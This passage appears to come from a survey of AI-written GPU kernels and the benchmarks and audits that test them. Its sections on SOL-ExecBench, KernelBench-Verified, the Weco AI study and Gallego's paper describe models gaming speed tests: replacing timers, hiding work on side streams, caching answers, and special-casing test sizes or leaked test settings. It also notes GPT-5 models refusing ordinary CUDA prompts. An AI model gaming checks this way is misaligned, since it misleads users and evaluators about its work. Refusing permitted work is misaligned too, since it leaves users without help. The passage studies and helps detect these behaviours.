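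CUDA-L1 was also tested on the tasks it had trained on. The results are useful to someone who wants fast programs for those 250 tasks, but they don't show how well the model would do on new ones. The paper's comparison with other methods suggests that the training mattered less than the averages imply. A search with an unmodified DeepSeek-R1 reached a median speedup of 1.17x, and ordinary reinforcement learning without the earlier programs in the prompt reached 1.33x.

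DeepReinforce's next system, CUDA-L2, targets only 16-bit matrix multiplication. *CUDA L2 Surpassing cuBLAS Performance for Matrix Multiplication* describes training a model first on more CUDA code, then with rewards for speedups on many kinds of kernels, and finally on matrix multiplication across many sizes. In the last stage, the reward depends on running time, with deductions for numerical error and long code, and the prompt includes profiler measurements. Matrix multiplication is a much harder target than most of KernelBench because cuBLAS is already close to the hardware limit for large matrices. Any gains are more likely at awkward sizes, where cuBLAS's heuristic may choose a poor tile.

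### CUDA Agent and the case for a coarser reward

The strongest KernelBench result from reinforcement learning came in early 2026 from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. For *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model create training tasks by combining up to five PyTorch operations at a time. They removed tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's, to avoid testing on the training tasks. They also removed tasks with constant outputs and tasks that took PyTorch less than 1 ms, since both kinds had been among the main faults of the early KernelBench. They ended up with 6,000 tasks.

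Their agent works like a programmer at a terminal. It can read and edit files, compile, test and profile for up to 200 turns. The reward has only four levels:

- −1 for a wrong kernel
- 1 for a correct one
- 2 if it takes at least about 5% less time than eager PyTorch
- 3 if it also saves that much compared with torch.compile

Kevin's formula would reward a 60x speedup on a badly written task far more than a difficult 1.1x speedup on a matrix multiplication, but the coarser reward used by Dai and colleagues gives both 3 points. It also reduces the incentive to cheat, since a fake 100x speedup earns no more than a real 1.1x, but it gives the model no incentive to optimize further once it has beaten both baselines by 5%. Dai and colleagues report that it worked significantly better than rewarding the speedup itself.

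The researchers' first attempt at training collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of such models' training text, so the model gave many pieces of CUDA code tiny probabilities, and small rounding errors in those probabilities made training unstable. They solved this by training the model first on single attempts and then on its own successful sessions.

The table shows the results on all 250 tasks. The speedups are geometric means. Seed1.6 is the ByteDance model that CUDA Agent started from.

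| Model | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over eager PyTorch | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.95x | 0.69x |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.92x | 1.42x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.99x | 1.46x |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.60x | 2.11x |

In the paper's detailed results, CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 97%, 100% and 90% of tasks at Levels 1, 2 and 3. The abstract gives 100%, 100% and 92%, but only the detailed figures are consistent with the reported overall rate of 96.8%. The speedup over torch.compile was 1.52x on whole networks (Level 3) and 2.80x on short chains of operations (Level 2), where fusion helps most. The comparison includes no recent OpenAI model because GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 consistently refused prompts about CUDA.

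A geometric mean of 2.11x over a compiler is a far stronger result than CUDA-L1's 3.12x, because a few outlier tasks can't produce it and the model had not trained on the tasks. But the correctness check still uses KernelBench's five random inputs of a single size. The researchers blocked access to the test scripts and to PyTorch's ready-made functions, which stops a model from tampering with the timer or copying the reference, though a kernel can still exploit a task that asks for unnecessary work.

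Small models have improved too. In *KernelZero*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent tasks that a second model, the coder, still gets wrong. Training rewards speed only once the coder is reliably correct. The coder, which has 7 billion weights, wrote correct CUDA kernels on the first attempt for 75.8% of Level 1 tasks and 69.6% of Level 2 tasks, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, though these kernels were not necessarily fast.

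### General coding agents

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro beat torch.compile on two thirds of KernelBench without special training in CUDA. Later models competed on more important kernels in a 2026 contest at the MLSys conference, which timed kernels for serving language models on NVIDIA's B200. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's kernels, in which no person wrote or edited any line. The team switched freely between Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5.

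The team, from the University of Washington, placed first among fully automatic entries for gated delta networks, a substitute for attention that needs less computation, and third in sparse attention. It also placed second in the agent-assisted category for gated delta networks. There were 245 submissions. The rankings only compare the kernels with other entries, many of which also came from agents, and don't measure how close the kernels came to the hardware limit.

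In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate Triton kernels into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, which is normally the Triton compiler's job. Their September 2026 experiment compared the results with a strong baseline, Triton's own output after autotuning. Over 22 kernels, some of them tested on three generations of GPU, the model's versions ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's.

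The largest gain was on a kernel for weights compressed to one bit each. The model unpacked them directly into the form that the Tensor Cores need, a step the Triton compiler lacks. On FlashAttention the best gain was 1.37x. These results are more trustworthy than most because the researchers did not rely on random inputs alone to check the kernels. They also extended a verifier that analyzes PTX code mathematically. The reported range includes slowdowns, which kernel papers often leave out of their headline results.

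### Scoring against the hardware limit

As agents improve, speedup over PyTorch becomes less informative, because it depends so much on how slow PyTorch is. In March 2026, NVIDIA published *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark meant to fix this. It gives agents 235 pieces of code from 124 mostly current AI models to speed up on a B200. A fifth of the tasks are backward passes, which KernelBench lacks. Many tasks use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and most come in about 16 input sizes.

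"SOL" stands for speed of light, NVIDIA's name for the hardware limit. A program called SOLAR estimates it for every task from the arithmetic and the memory traffic of a perfectly fused kernel. The score then depends on three running times, that of the new kernel (T), of a baseline (B) and of the limit (L):

score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

An incorrect kernel scores 0, one as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 60 scores 0.83.

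Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on all the tasks, in rounds, with each round building on the best solutions so far. Measured against the PyTorch reference, the median score was 0.732, which means that a typical solution closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. That sounds close to finished, but the gap was enormous. *SOLAR* (2026) reports how many times longer than the limit eager PyTorch takes in each category. Dividing that by the agents' speedup gives a rough idea of what is left:

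| Category | Tasks | PyTorch's time / limit | Agents' median score | Agents' median speedup | Agents' time / limit, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 11.0 | 0.688 | 2.0x | 5.5 |
| Chains of operations | 82 | 10.2 | 0.761 | 2.7x | 4 |
| 8-bit and 4-bit kernels | 33 | 35.8 | 0.757 | 2.9x | 12 |
| Kernels for serving language models | 26 | 18.8 | 0.789 | 3.4x | 5.5 |

The last column mixes two kinds of average, but calculating it from the scores gives nearly the same values. In the third category, a solution that takes about 12 times the hardware's minimum time still scores 0.76, because PyTorch takes 36 times the minimum. The score was meant to make the results independent of the choice of baseline, but it does so only partly. Lin and colleagues address this by making the agents' own solutions the new baseline. A later entry has to beat those solutions to score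 above 0.5, so the 0.732 can't be compared with scores against the new baseline.

The results understate the agents' ability for two reasons. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, which ruled out many of the tools that kernel engineers rely on. The limit is also optimistic, since it assumes that a whole chain of operations can run as one perfect kernel and ignores launch time. But the formula alone can't explain a gap of four to twelve times. On KernelBench Hard, an independent benchmark, the best mean was also less than a quarter of the hardware limit.

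Across all solutions, the NVIDIA team also found almost no correlation (0.10) between speedup and distance from the limit. Some solutions were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the limit. Among solutions with a 3x speedup, some had closed less than a fifth of the gap and others more than four fifths.

The agents cheated often. NVIDIA's checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

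- 259 did the calculation in a lower precision than the task required and converted the result back.
- 134 replaced the functions that measure time.
- 100 hid work on a second stream, as CUDA-L1's programs had.
- 67 saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it again while the timer was running.

The remaining few used rarer tricks. In one of the subtler cases, the program recorded a CUDA graph but launched the kernel on a different stream, so the graph was empty. The kernel still ran once during the recording and left the right answer in memory. Every timed run then replayed the empty graph and finished in almost no time. As with Sakana's idle kernel, this could have begun as a programming mistake that happened to be rewarded.

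NVIDIA's test program now gives every run fresh inputs at new memory addresses, clears the cache, checks that no one has replaced the timing functions and forbids extra streams. A language model reads all submissions for tricks that these checks miss, and a person reviews any solution before it becomes a new baseline. The ban on extra streams also blocks some legitimate optimizations, but Lin and colleagues accept this because large language model kernels seldom benefit from them.

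### Kernels that span several GPUs

Large models run on many GPUs, which spend part of their time exchanging data. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench*, published in June 2026, tests whether AI models can write kernels for this exchange. Each of its 87 tasks is a program from a real code library that uses PyTorch with NCCL, NVIDIA's standard library for communication between GPUs. The model has to replace the program with a CUDA kernel that reads and writes the other GPUs' memory directly over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one machine. Most of the original programs run far below the limit that NVLink sets, which leaves plenty of room for speedups.

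The table shows how many of the 87 tasks each model solved, and how many of its solutions were also faster than the original.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Also faster | Correct, three attempts | Also faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 22 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 12 | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 12 | 31 | 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
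| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The best model solved just under a third of the tasks in one attempt. Together AI writes in its summary that fewer than a quarter of the correct solutions beat the original, but its own table contradicts this. Of GPT-5.5's 28 correct solutions, 22 beat the original, so the main difficulty is writing a correct kernel.

The weaker models' code often didn't compile. The stronger models' code usually compiled but then returned wrong results or froze because the GPUs were waiting for each other. Writing a multi-GPU kernel requires keeping track of which GPU holds which data and in what order they exchange it, which is harder than getting the CUDA syntax right. The models did best on tasks that split a long text across GPUs, where the three leading models each solved 7 of 12 at the first attempt. On tasks that split individual layers, a standard technique for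 large language models, no model solved more than 3 of 17.

A single attempt understates what these models can do, so Together AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a terminal, the compiler's messages, the tests and its own earlier attempts. The number of correct solutions rose from 24 to 35, and 26 of the 35 were faster than the original code. The model stopped improving after about 20 rounds. It had used the feedback to fix wrong tensor shapes and simple crashes, but not coordination errors. Similar feedback had helped more on the first KernelBench, where it more than doubled R1's score.

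Some of the successful kernels are still valuable. One combines a matrix multiplication with the step that collects the results from all GPUs, and sends data while it is still calculating. It took 87.9 microseconds, compared with 320.6 for the original, a speedup of 3.6x. That is still about 18 times the hardware limit of 4.99 microseconds.

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote a kernel for a step in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software. No optimized public version of that step existed. The original program collects the scores for all 32,000 words and word pieces from four GPUs before it discards the unlikely ones. The new kernel reads what it needs directly from the other GPUs, then filters the scores and does the remaining arithmetic in one pass. Together AI checked it in 100 randomized runs on four H100s. A kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for a network that processes very long sequences lost speed as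 the sequences grew longer.

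## Audits of the claimed speedups, 2025 to 2026

By early 2026, agents were writing kernels that ran about twice as fast as PyTorch's on KernelBench. Other researchers then re-tested such results and the benchmark itself. They found that some kernels passed the checks without doing the required computation, and many more seemed fast only because the PyTorch baseline was slow. When researchers at Meta and Stanford corrected for both problems in July 2026, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, which is slower than PyTorch. Users can still gain speed by using the generated kernels only where they are faster than PyTorch.

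### KernelBench v0.1

The Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench in 2025 and listed four common ways in which generated programs get speedups they don't deserve:

- The program contains no CUDA code and calls ready-made functions from PyTorch or cuBLAS instead.
- It contains a CUDA kernel but never runs it.
- The kernel does nothing, and its output array still holds the reference answer, as happened to Sakana.
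- The timer misses part of the work, for example because the program does it on a second stream.

A program that only calls PyTorch can still be correct and fast, so it misleads people about the model's skill more than about the speedup. Idle kernels and hidden streams produce false speedups.

The lab's main fix was to enlarge the tasks after Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, pointed out that many were too short. On an H100, PyTorch's time for multiplying a batch of matrices rose from 0.104 ms to 8.47 ms, and its time for ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. But longer tasks also increase the apparent speedup of a kernel that skips the work. If a launch takes 0.005 ms, a kernel that does nothing would have looked 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch on the old ReLU task and about 1,400 times as fast on the new one, though a figure that large is easy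 to spot.

The lab also rewrote tasks whose steps canceled out, such as one that enlarged an image and then shrank it. Recurrent networks now take their memory as an explicit input, so it doesn't carry over from one test run to the next.

To catch kernels that work only on certain kinds of input, the lab added a function that draws inputs from five distributions. Some include negative numbers, some contain only positive ones, and one produces more extreme values than usual. But researchers have to turn the function on themselves. The ReLU task kept its default inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5 later exploited that limited range.

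The lab's comparison with the hardware limit can detect times that are impossibly short, but it misses a kernel that skips half its work and still takes longer than the limit. The lab had also found that new exploits kept appearing after it fixed the old ones. It therefore advised researchers to read the code of any kernel with a high score.

### A tolerance larger than the answer

One fault survived the revision. KernelBench's tolerance is now 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, and an array of zeros still passes if the correct values are smaller than that. Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 Level 1 tasks in September 2026 and found four with this problem:

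| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in 32-bit | Zeros pass in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Dividing an array by its overall size (Frobenius norm) | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Finding the minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| Dividing each row by its length (L2 norm) | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Making a softmax task longer worsens the fault, because each row's total of one is then spread over more numbers.

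Two kernels in the researchers' own results had passed this way. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. But each output was only about 0.001, well within the tolerance. The kernel scored 1.741x, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days.

The other kernel scored a 283x speedup but wrote only 0.3% of its output. The researchers investigated because they knew such a speedup was impossible. The task reads and writes about 6.4 GB in 16-bit numbers, which takes an A100 at least 3.2 ms at 2 TB per second, so PyTorch would have had to take at least 0.9 seconds for the speedup to be real.

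KernelBench's automatic cheating detector missed both kernels because it checks for calls to library functions, and neither kernel contained any. Both kernels appeared even without a search or training that rewards speed.

Agarwal and colleagues replaced the check with the three tests they recommend. These cover relative error, how much of the output is filled, and guaranteed properties such as softmax rows summing to 1. The overall error had to be below 2% of the magnitude of the correct output, and the largest single error below 5% of the largest correct value. Each speedup also had to hold up when timed again in a separate process.

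They write that any one of the three tests would have caught both kernels. That seems wrong for the 1.741x kernel. The error test and the row sums would have caught it, but the third test would probably have missed it, because the kernel applied softmax to every block and so presumably filled its whole output.

Audits can also reject good kernels. Over 19 experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found ten errors in their own measurements, two of which had hidden real speedups. In one case, they had given the reference and the generated program different random weights, which made three correct convolution kernels appear to be off by 140%. They found four of the ten errors by running a known good kernel through the whole test.

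### What GPT-5.6 gained

Removing the four faulty tasks left 56. GPT-5.6 wrote correct Triton kernels for 51 of them, and 22 of those kernels ran faster than the fastest of three PyTorch baselines on an A100. The median speedup of the 22 was 1.235x and the highest was 3.057x. A user would keep PyTorch for the other 34 tasks, so the median speedup over all 56 is 1x.

One of the gains was in multiplying upper triangular matrices, which are zero below the diagonal. PyTorch computes the full product and then discards the lower half, while GPT-5.6's kernel computes only the upper half.

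The paper reports 22 speedups both before and after verification, even though re-timing eliminated three. The three convolutions that the faulty test first rejected may have replaced them in the count. The result is still one of the more reliable ones, because the baseline was strong and the researchers checked each kernel separately, but it covers only single operations on one type of GPU.

Open models did far worse. The best one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with three rounds of attempts, solved 30.4% of the tasks and beat PyTorch on three of them. It solved none of the eight convolutions, while GPT-5.6 solved seven.

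### KernelBench-Verified

In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on all three levels of KernelBench, using an H200 GPU. Each model made five independent attempts at each task, without seeing errors or running times, and the researchers kept the fastest correct kernel. They changed the usual test in two ways.

First, they switched on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline, which takes one line of code. Otherwise, a generated program could get a large speedup just by using TF32.

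Second, each kernel had to give correct results for the original inputs and for the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Larger numbers can cause overflow, dividing by very small ones can cause numerical problems, and negative ones expose kernels that work only on positive numbers. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the input sizes, because CUDA programmers routinely write kernels for one known size.

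The table shows each model's geometric mean speedup over eager PyTorch on the tasks it solved. The researchers excluded the three tasks whose correct output is always zero.

| Model | Tasks solved | Speedup | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88x | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80x | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61x | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60x | 42.1% |
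| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57x | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48x | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47x | 40.9% |

No model's average speedup over PyTorch reached 1x on any level. The models solved far more tasks than they sped up, and those that solved more tasks did not tend to write faster kernels. Gemini 3 Flash solved almost 97% of the tasks, but its average kernel took about twice as long as PyTorch's.

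The speedups sometimes came with higher memory use. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more GPU memory at their peak than PyTorch. Its kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations but only 36% of the whole networks.

### Slow baselines and shortcuts

The new baseline lowered the scores more than the new inputs did. On Level 2, where most of the work is matrix multiplication and convolution, switching on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the extra inputs then lowered it to 0.85x. On Level 1, the extra inputs cut the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and TF32 then cut it to 0.90x.

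Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the 250 tasks were affected. On 53 tasks, the new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more. On another 29, the extra inputs exposed an incorrect kernel that had passed the usual test. Both happened on 6 more tasks, and neither happened on the remaining 162.

The most extreme shortcut was on the ReLU task. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5's program checked whether its input was 4,096 × 393,216, the size used in the test. If so, it returned the input unchanged, which scored 374x. For any other size, it ran a proper kernel. Testing on other sizes would therefore have missed the shortcut, but multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed it.

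A check against the hardware's memory bandwidth would also have exposed it. Reading and writing that array moves 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 ms at the H200's 4.8 TB per second. A real speedup of 374x would mean that PyTorch takes at least a second to compute a ReLU. This result raises a geometric mean over 99 tasks by about 6%, so it may account for more than a third of the drop that the extra inputs caused on Level 1.

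Other kernels failed because of ordinary mistakes. One computed the variance of its inputs by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, which is fast but magnifies rounding errors. It passed with inputs between 0 and 1, but when the inputs were three times as large, some outputs were off by 0.236.

Zhang and colleagues then had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers judged two legitimate, since they only hard-coded a loop's length to match the task, and called the other four hacks. One of the four, by Kimi K2.6, scored an 8.3x speedup on a loss function that multiplies about a billion predictions by labels and averages the results. The kernel matched the predictions with the wrong labels, but since both were random, the average barely changed.

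Another of the four hardly fits the label. The task is to compute running products of random numbers between 0 and 1. After about 150 numbers, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero. GPT-5.5's kernel stopped there and left the rest of the row at zero. This is correct for any ordinary input, because a product that has reached zero stays zero. But the 4.3x speedup depends on the test data, since on numbers close to 1 the kernel could not stop early and might lose its advantage.

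The count of four is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues describe eight more kernels, which only one of the two models had flagged, as mathematically incorrect but within the tolerance. That makes 12 faulty kernels out of 453, or 2.6%. Even so, most of the speedups that passed the stricter test seem to be real.

### Was the new baseline too strict?

The new test may have penalized programs that didn't use TF32, whereas the old one inflated the scores of those that did. On one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5 left the matrix multiplication to cuBLAS and fused the four small steps that followed it. The program scored 0.21x against the TF32 baseline. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication takes up most of the time, so fusing the other steps saves almost nothing. That would explain a score close to 1x, but not one as low as 0.21x.

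They estimate that PyTorch needs about 0.8 ms for the multiplication and 0.15 ms for the rest, so a score of 0.21x means GPT-5.5's program took about 4.5 ms. The most likely explanation is that its multiplication ran in full 32-bit arithmetic, without the TF32 setting that the baseline had. A user could have enabled TF32 in the generated program by adding one line. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalizes programs that call cuBLAS, and consider this intentional. If many programs ran at this disadvantage, 0.88x understates how fast GPT-5.5's kernels can run.

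The second experiment avoids the problem by telling the models to optimize for BF16, in which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores without any special setting. GPT-5.5 then averaged 0.90x on Level 1, 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3, or about 1.2x overall when weighted by the number of tasks it solved. The program that had scored 0.21x reached 1.70x. Fusion also helps more in BF16, because the multiplication finishes sooner and the small steps take up a larger share of the time. But the models solved fewer tasks. GPT-5.5's solve rate on Level 2 fell from 99% to 84.5%.

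The average speedup also depends on the error tolerance. Zhang and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.001. With KernelBench's usual limit of 0.0001, GPT-5.5's Level 1 average rises from 0.90x to 1.25x because the stricter limit rejects kernels for 16 tasks, and rejected kernels don't count toward the average. Most of the rejected kernels are slow ones that add up long rows of numbers. Over all three levels, the stricter limit would raise GPT-5.5's average from 0.88x to about 0.98x.

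Using eager PyTorch as the baseline favored the models on Level 2, where torch.compile would have been harder to beat. GPT-5.5's 1.63x speedup in BF16 would probably be smaller against torch.compile.

### What a mean below 1x hides

No one has to use a kernel that is slower than PyTorch. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for four tasks, with speedups of 2.0x, 1.2x, 0.5x and 0.4x. The geometric mean is

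(2.0 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.83

If the user keeps PyTorch for the last two tasks, their speedups become 1x:

(2.0 × 1.2 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 1.24

The same four kernels therefore average a 17% loss of speed without this fallback and a 24% gain with it. The first figure measures how well the model writes kernels in general, while the second is closer to what a user would gain. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks in KernelBench-Verified, so its mean with a fallback must be above 1x, though Zhang and colleagues don't calculate it.

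*KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) builds the fallback into an agent. It starts from the code that torch.compile produces, uses a profiler to find slow kernels and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them. It then times the complete program and reverts to the torch.compile version if the new one is more than about 3% slower. The table shows its speedups over torch.compile on an H200.

| | Tasks | Tasks above 1.03x | Mean speedup on those | Mean speedup on all tasks |
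|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100 | 36 | 2.54x | 1.40x |
| Level 2 | 100 | 23 | 1.84x | 1.15x |
| Level 3 | 50 | 11 | 1.37x | 1.07x |

If every remaining task ran at exactly 1x, the other columns would give the values in the last column. So all of the gain comes from 70 of the 250 tasks, and the mean speedup over all 250 is about 1.23x.

Some of that gain comes from the number format. KernelOPT warned the model against TF32 in one prompt and recommended it in another, then used numerical checks to choose which kernels to keep. Poddar and colleagues say their speedups include gains from changes in precision. They also found that a faster kernel did not always make the complete program faster, so KernelOPT times both.

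A fallback requires the user to time both versions on each GPU and input size, and choosing the faster of two noisy measurements makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. The fallback also does not protect against a wrong kernel that passes the tests, because such a kernel often looks like the fastest option.

The average speedup also depends on whether a paper uses the arithmetic or geometric mean. *LLM4LLM* (2026), which compares kernel-writing systems, reports an arithmetic mean speedup of 1.36x and a geometric mean of 1.21x for Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer on KernelBench Level 2.

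### Correct kernels that run slowly

In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of generating Triton kernels on 176 tasks. They added a few extreme values to some inputs to catch kernels that work only on typical data. Of the kernels that passed, 46.6% were slower than eager PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008x. In KernelBench-Verified, about 46% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also failed to beat PyTorch.

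A kernel's speedup on one GPU is a poor guide to its speedup on another. On an A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on an L20, another NVIDIA data center card. For a typical kernel, the speedup on the best of six GPUs was about twice that on the worst, and in the most extreme case it was 21 times as high.

The systems that Wang and colleagues tested were much weaker than the best models of 2026, and none solved more than 30.7% of the tasks. None solved any of the six tasks on quantization, which compresses numbers to 8 or 4 bits. Many of the failures came from combining steps that were each correct. One kernel had to average the exponentials of an array, and it padded the array with zeros. This is a common technique that doesn't change a plain sum, but the exponential of zero is one, so each padded position added one to the total.

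In *Correct but Slow*, Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) examined 22 kernels in Triton and TileLang, a similar language, and found a more extreme gap. A LayerNorm kernel in TileLang passed KernelBench's correctness check but ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch. That kernel would count as a failure under the fast_1 score, so the finding matters mainly for studies that report only correctness, as NVIDIA did for its loop with DeepSeek-R1.

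Li and colleagues traced most of the slow normalization kernels to mistakes a programmer can fix, such as summing numbers one at a time instead of in parallel. Convolutions and large matrix multiplications stayed slower than PyTorch even after repair, mainly because of limits in the compilers and their autotuning. Two measurements, speed relative to the standard library and distance from the hardware limit, together identified every slow kernel in the set.

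### Whether agents do better

The main objection to KernelBench-Verified is that its models had to write kernels without seeing compiler errors, timings or profiler output, which nobody does in practice. Such feedback had more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's score on the original KernelBench, and CUDA Agent, which also relies on it, averaged a 2.11x speedup over torch.compile. Zhang and colleagues accept the objection and cite CUDA Agent, but they did not re-test that system with their own inputs and baseline.

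Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.61x in KernelBench-Verified and about 1.23x in KernelOPT, on the same type of GPU. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, and KernelOPT's fallback alone would have lifted the 0.61x above 1x. It is therefore unclear how much KernelOPT's profiler and repeated attempts contributed.

KernelBenchX suggests that feedback mostly repairs broken kernels. GEAK, an agent and one of its five methods, revised its kernels over three rounds. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while their average speedup fell from 1.58x to 1.44x. Wang and colleagues conclude that refinement improves correctness but not performance.

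Much of that fall comes from including kernels that GEAK had just repaired. After the first revision, these averaged 1.16x, compared with 1.58x for kernels that already worked, so including them lowers the average even though the user now has more useful kernels. But few of GEAK's edits were meant to improve speed. In one task, it needed two revisions to produce a correct kernel, which ran at 0.076x. GEAK used DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger models may make better use of timings and profiles.

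### Reward hacking during long searches

Feedback also gives an agent more chances to exploit the test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by the company Weco AI, tried to measure how often this happens. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up each of 43 KernelBench tasks and saw only the speedup of the isolated kernel. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete training program and measured whether training became faster.

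In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but did not speed up training, or the training test failed. On a second benchmark, which covers scheduling, packing and similar problems, the corresponding rate was 46.8%. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study as an appendix. Without countermeasures, the rates on the kernel tasks were 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

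The study defines reward hacking very broadly, counting all of these cases. A real 1.5x speedup of an operation that takes 1% of the training time saves only 0.3%, which measurement noise can easily hide. KernelBench also asks only for a forward pass, so a kernel without a backward pass can do what the task requires and still fail in training. The 73.8% figure is better evidence that speedups of isolated kernels rarely carry over to training than that agents cheat three quarters of the time.

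The trend over the search is more informative, because the definition stays the same throughout. The share of tasks with a faster kernel but no faster training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. A longer search therefore produced many more speedups that did not carry over. (Each run lasted 100 steps, so the final figure should be close to the overall rate, and the study doesn't explain why it is 16 points lower.)

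The researchers also had the agent review its own work for signs of reward hacking. When it did so after every new best result, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviews after a random 15% of steps lowered the rate to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower it. There is no obvious reason why only 15% should work, so some of the effect may be chance.

A later experiment with the same design, reported in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), had a more encouraging result. A program repeatedly rewrote an agent's software and kept the versions that scored best on tasks other than kernel writing. On a subset of KernelBench, later versions engaged in less reward hacking than earlier ones, although the program never measured reward hacking when choosing which versions to keep. The researchers could not tell which rewrite was responsible.

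In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimize scientific and cryptographic kernels for an Apple chip. Each kernel had to work for any input size or setting, but the models saw results for only a few of these sizes or settings. Gallego then tested the best kernels on a setting that the search had not used. Of 53 kernels that had become at least 5% faster, 16 (30%) gave wrong answers or lost their speed advantage on the new setting.

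Gallego read the code of all 16 to find out why:

- Nine had a fast path for the tested settings and a neglected one for everything else, or had in some other way been tuned only to what the test measured.
- Two gave wrong answers on the new setting.
- Three used a method that suited only the kind of data in the test.
- Two were real improvements, but the starting kernel was already at the hardware limit on the new setting.

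In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a Fourier transform kernel that used fast code for the tested sizes and a much slower method for others. Its speedup was 2.95x on the tested sizes and 0.23x on a new size. Such a kernel would still be useful to a company that runs only the tested sizes, which is why Zhang and colleagues allow specialization by size, but Gallego's tasks explicitly prohibited it.

Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the setting reserved for the final test. In four runs, the models wrote a separate fast path for that setting, and the kernels passed. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, these paths disappeared. One of GPT-5.5's kernels had run at 2.31x on the reserved setting, and its replacement ran at 0.68x.

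## AI-written kernels in production, 2025 to 2026

Meta runs AI-written kernels in the models that choose ads for its apps. Meta says its agent KernelEvolve raised one model's training throughput, the amount of data it processes per second, by more than 25%, and another model's inference throughput by more than 60%. Few companies publish such figures for a whole model instead of a single kernel. Google, Databricks, Together AI and LinkedIn have also reported results. Each company measured its own work, and some sell the system they tested.

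### Meta's shortage of kernels

Meta describes KernelEvolve in a paper, *KernelEvolve* (2026), and in an engineering blog post, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026). Meta runs more than 1,500 ad-ranking models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA accelerators. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one of these platforms, and has to redo much of the tuning when a new generation of chips arrives within 12 to 18 months.

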